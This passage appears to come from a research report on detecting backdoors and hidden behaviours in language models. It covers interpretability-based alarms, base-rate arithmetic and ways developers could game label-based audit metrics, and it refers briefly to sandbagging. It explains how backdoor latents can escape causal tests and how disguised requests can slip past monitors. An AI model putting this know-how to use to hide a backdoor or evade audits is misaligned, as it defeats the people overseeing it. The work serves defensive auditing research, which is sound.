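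Johnston and colleagues used attribution patching to build detectors based on how much each attention head affected the answer. On average, these did no better than detectors based on activations. Among detectors that used only trusted data, the best of each kind had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral, while on Llama the best attribution detector scored 0.73 and the best activation detector 0.76. The two kinds of detector had results across tasks with a correlation of only 0.60, and the attribution detectors sometimes did slightly better than chance where the activation detectors failed completely. This suggests that attributions and activations carry partly different information, although simply joining the two did not improve detection.

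A causal test also misses latents that matter only in situations the auditor hasn't tried. A latent that implements a backdoor may have no effect until the trigger appears. Even then, switching it off may change little if the model has another way to produce the same behaviour.

Strengthening a latent avoids part of this problem but can cause false alarms. Kassem and colleagues took the latents they had found and strengthened them in the original models, before any harmful fine-tuning, and this often produced the planted behaviour there too. A latent can therefore cause harm when strengthened, even in a model that never uses it that way. The auditor needs evidence that the latent becomes active on its own in a situation where its effect would be harmful.

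### Concentrating on high-stakes situations

Unexplained activity matters more when a model is changing security settings than when it is writing a limerick. An alarm that monitors individual requests could give more weight to high-stakes requests, or ignore low-stakes ones.

As an illustration, suppose a company receives a million requests, ten of which contain a backdoor's trigger. The alarm flags 90% of triggered requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. If it covers every request, it produces nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Now suppose only 10,000 of the requests are high-stakes, and these include eight of the ten triggers. If the alarm covers only those requests, it produces about seven correct alarms and ten false ones, so about 42% of its alarms are correct.

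The improvement comes with more missed triggers, about three of the ten instead of one. The alarm would be no use against a model that slants everyday advice, since each conversation looks unimportant and the harm adds up over many of them. Someone also has to decide which requests are high-stakes, and an attacker may make a dangerous request look routine.

High-stakes requests may also have a higher false-alarm rate. Many involve code or specialised documents, and an SAE can reconstruct unfamiliar text badly even when the model is harmless. If the alarm flagged 1% of harmless high-stakes requests instead of 0.1%, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The company would need a separate threshold for each kind of request, and enough harmless examples to set each one.

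### Deciding what to investigate first

An alarm that is right 15% of the time is a poor basis for rejecting a model, but it can still be a good way to choose which models to examine more closely. If ten of 1,000 models hide something, an alarm with the assumed 90% sensitivity and 5% false-alarm rate flags about 59 models, including nine of those ten. A random selection of 59 models would include, on average, only 0.6 of the ten.

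A second test can then narrow down the flagged models. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, a model flagged by both tests has about a 77% chance of having hidden behaviour. Independence is a strong assumption, because if both tests respond to unfamiliar text or to a model's unusual behaviour, they will often be wrong about the same models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* similarly describes its method for comparing models as a first step for discovery that researchers must follow with rigorous validation. That validation takes investigators' time. In this example, about 50 of the 59 investigations would concern harmless models, and each of those could still end in a wrong accusation, as the sandbagging game showed.

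Models that don't set off the alarm would get less attention, so its misses would be harder to discover. The auditor could investigate a random sample of these models, but the sample is unlikely to include a miss when misses are rare. If one of the 941 models that passed were flawed, a sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including it. She would learn more about misses by testing the alarm on models with planted behaviours.

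### What a reward for a small remainder would do

If a regulator or customer preferred models with fewer unexplained latents, a developer could satisfy them by understanding its model better, but it would be easier to accept vaguer descriptions of the latents.

For example, automated labelling often tests a description on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the latent. A description so broad that it fits every activating passage and half of the others would have an accuracy of 0.75, which would fail a pass mark of 0.8 but meet one of 0.62. If the latent fires in one passage in a thousand, the description would predict about 500 activations for every real one. Under the lower pass mark, it would still count as an explanation, even though it would give the auditor almost no idea what the latent does.

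Looser labels would reduce false alarms but also hide harmful latents. If the developer used them to cut the auditor's 6,550 blank entries to 1,000, and harmful latents were as likely as others to get a vague label, then on average fewer than one of the five harmful latents would remain blank.

There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has done this, but a team could drift towards vaguer labels without noticing if it tried several labelling methods and kept the one that explained the most latents. Developers could also shrink the remainder by using a smaller dictionary, which has fewer latents to explain, or by letting more latents be active at once, which lowers the reconstruction error.

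An outside evaluator could make this harder by fixing the dictionary settings and pass mark in advance, and testing the descriptions on text the developer has never seen. TrojAI tested its detectors in a similar way. Each team submitted its software to a US government standards agency, which ran it offline on models the team could not inspect. The teams therefore could not tune their detectors by hand to the test models, but Reese and colleagues still found that some detectors had fitted the models available for training too closely.

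The evaluator could also secretly add some latents with random directions to the dictionary before the developer labels it. If the descriptions of these random latents pass nearly as often as those of the trained latents, the pass mark is too low for a blank entry to mean much.
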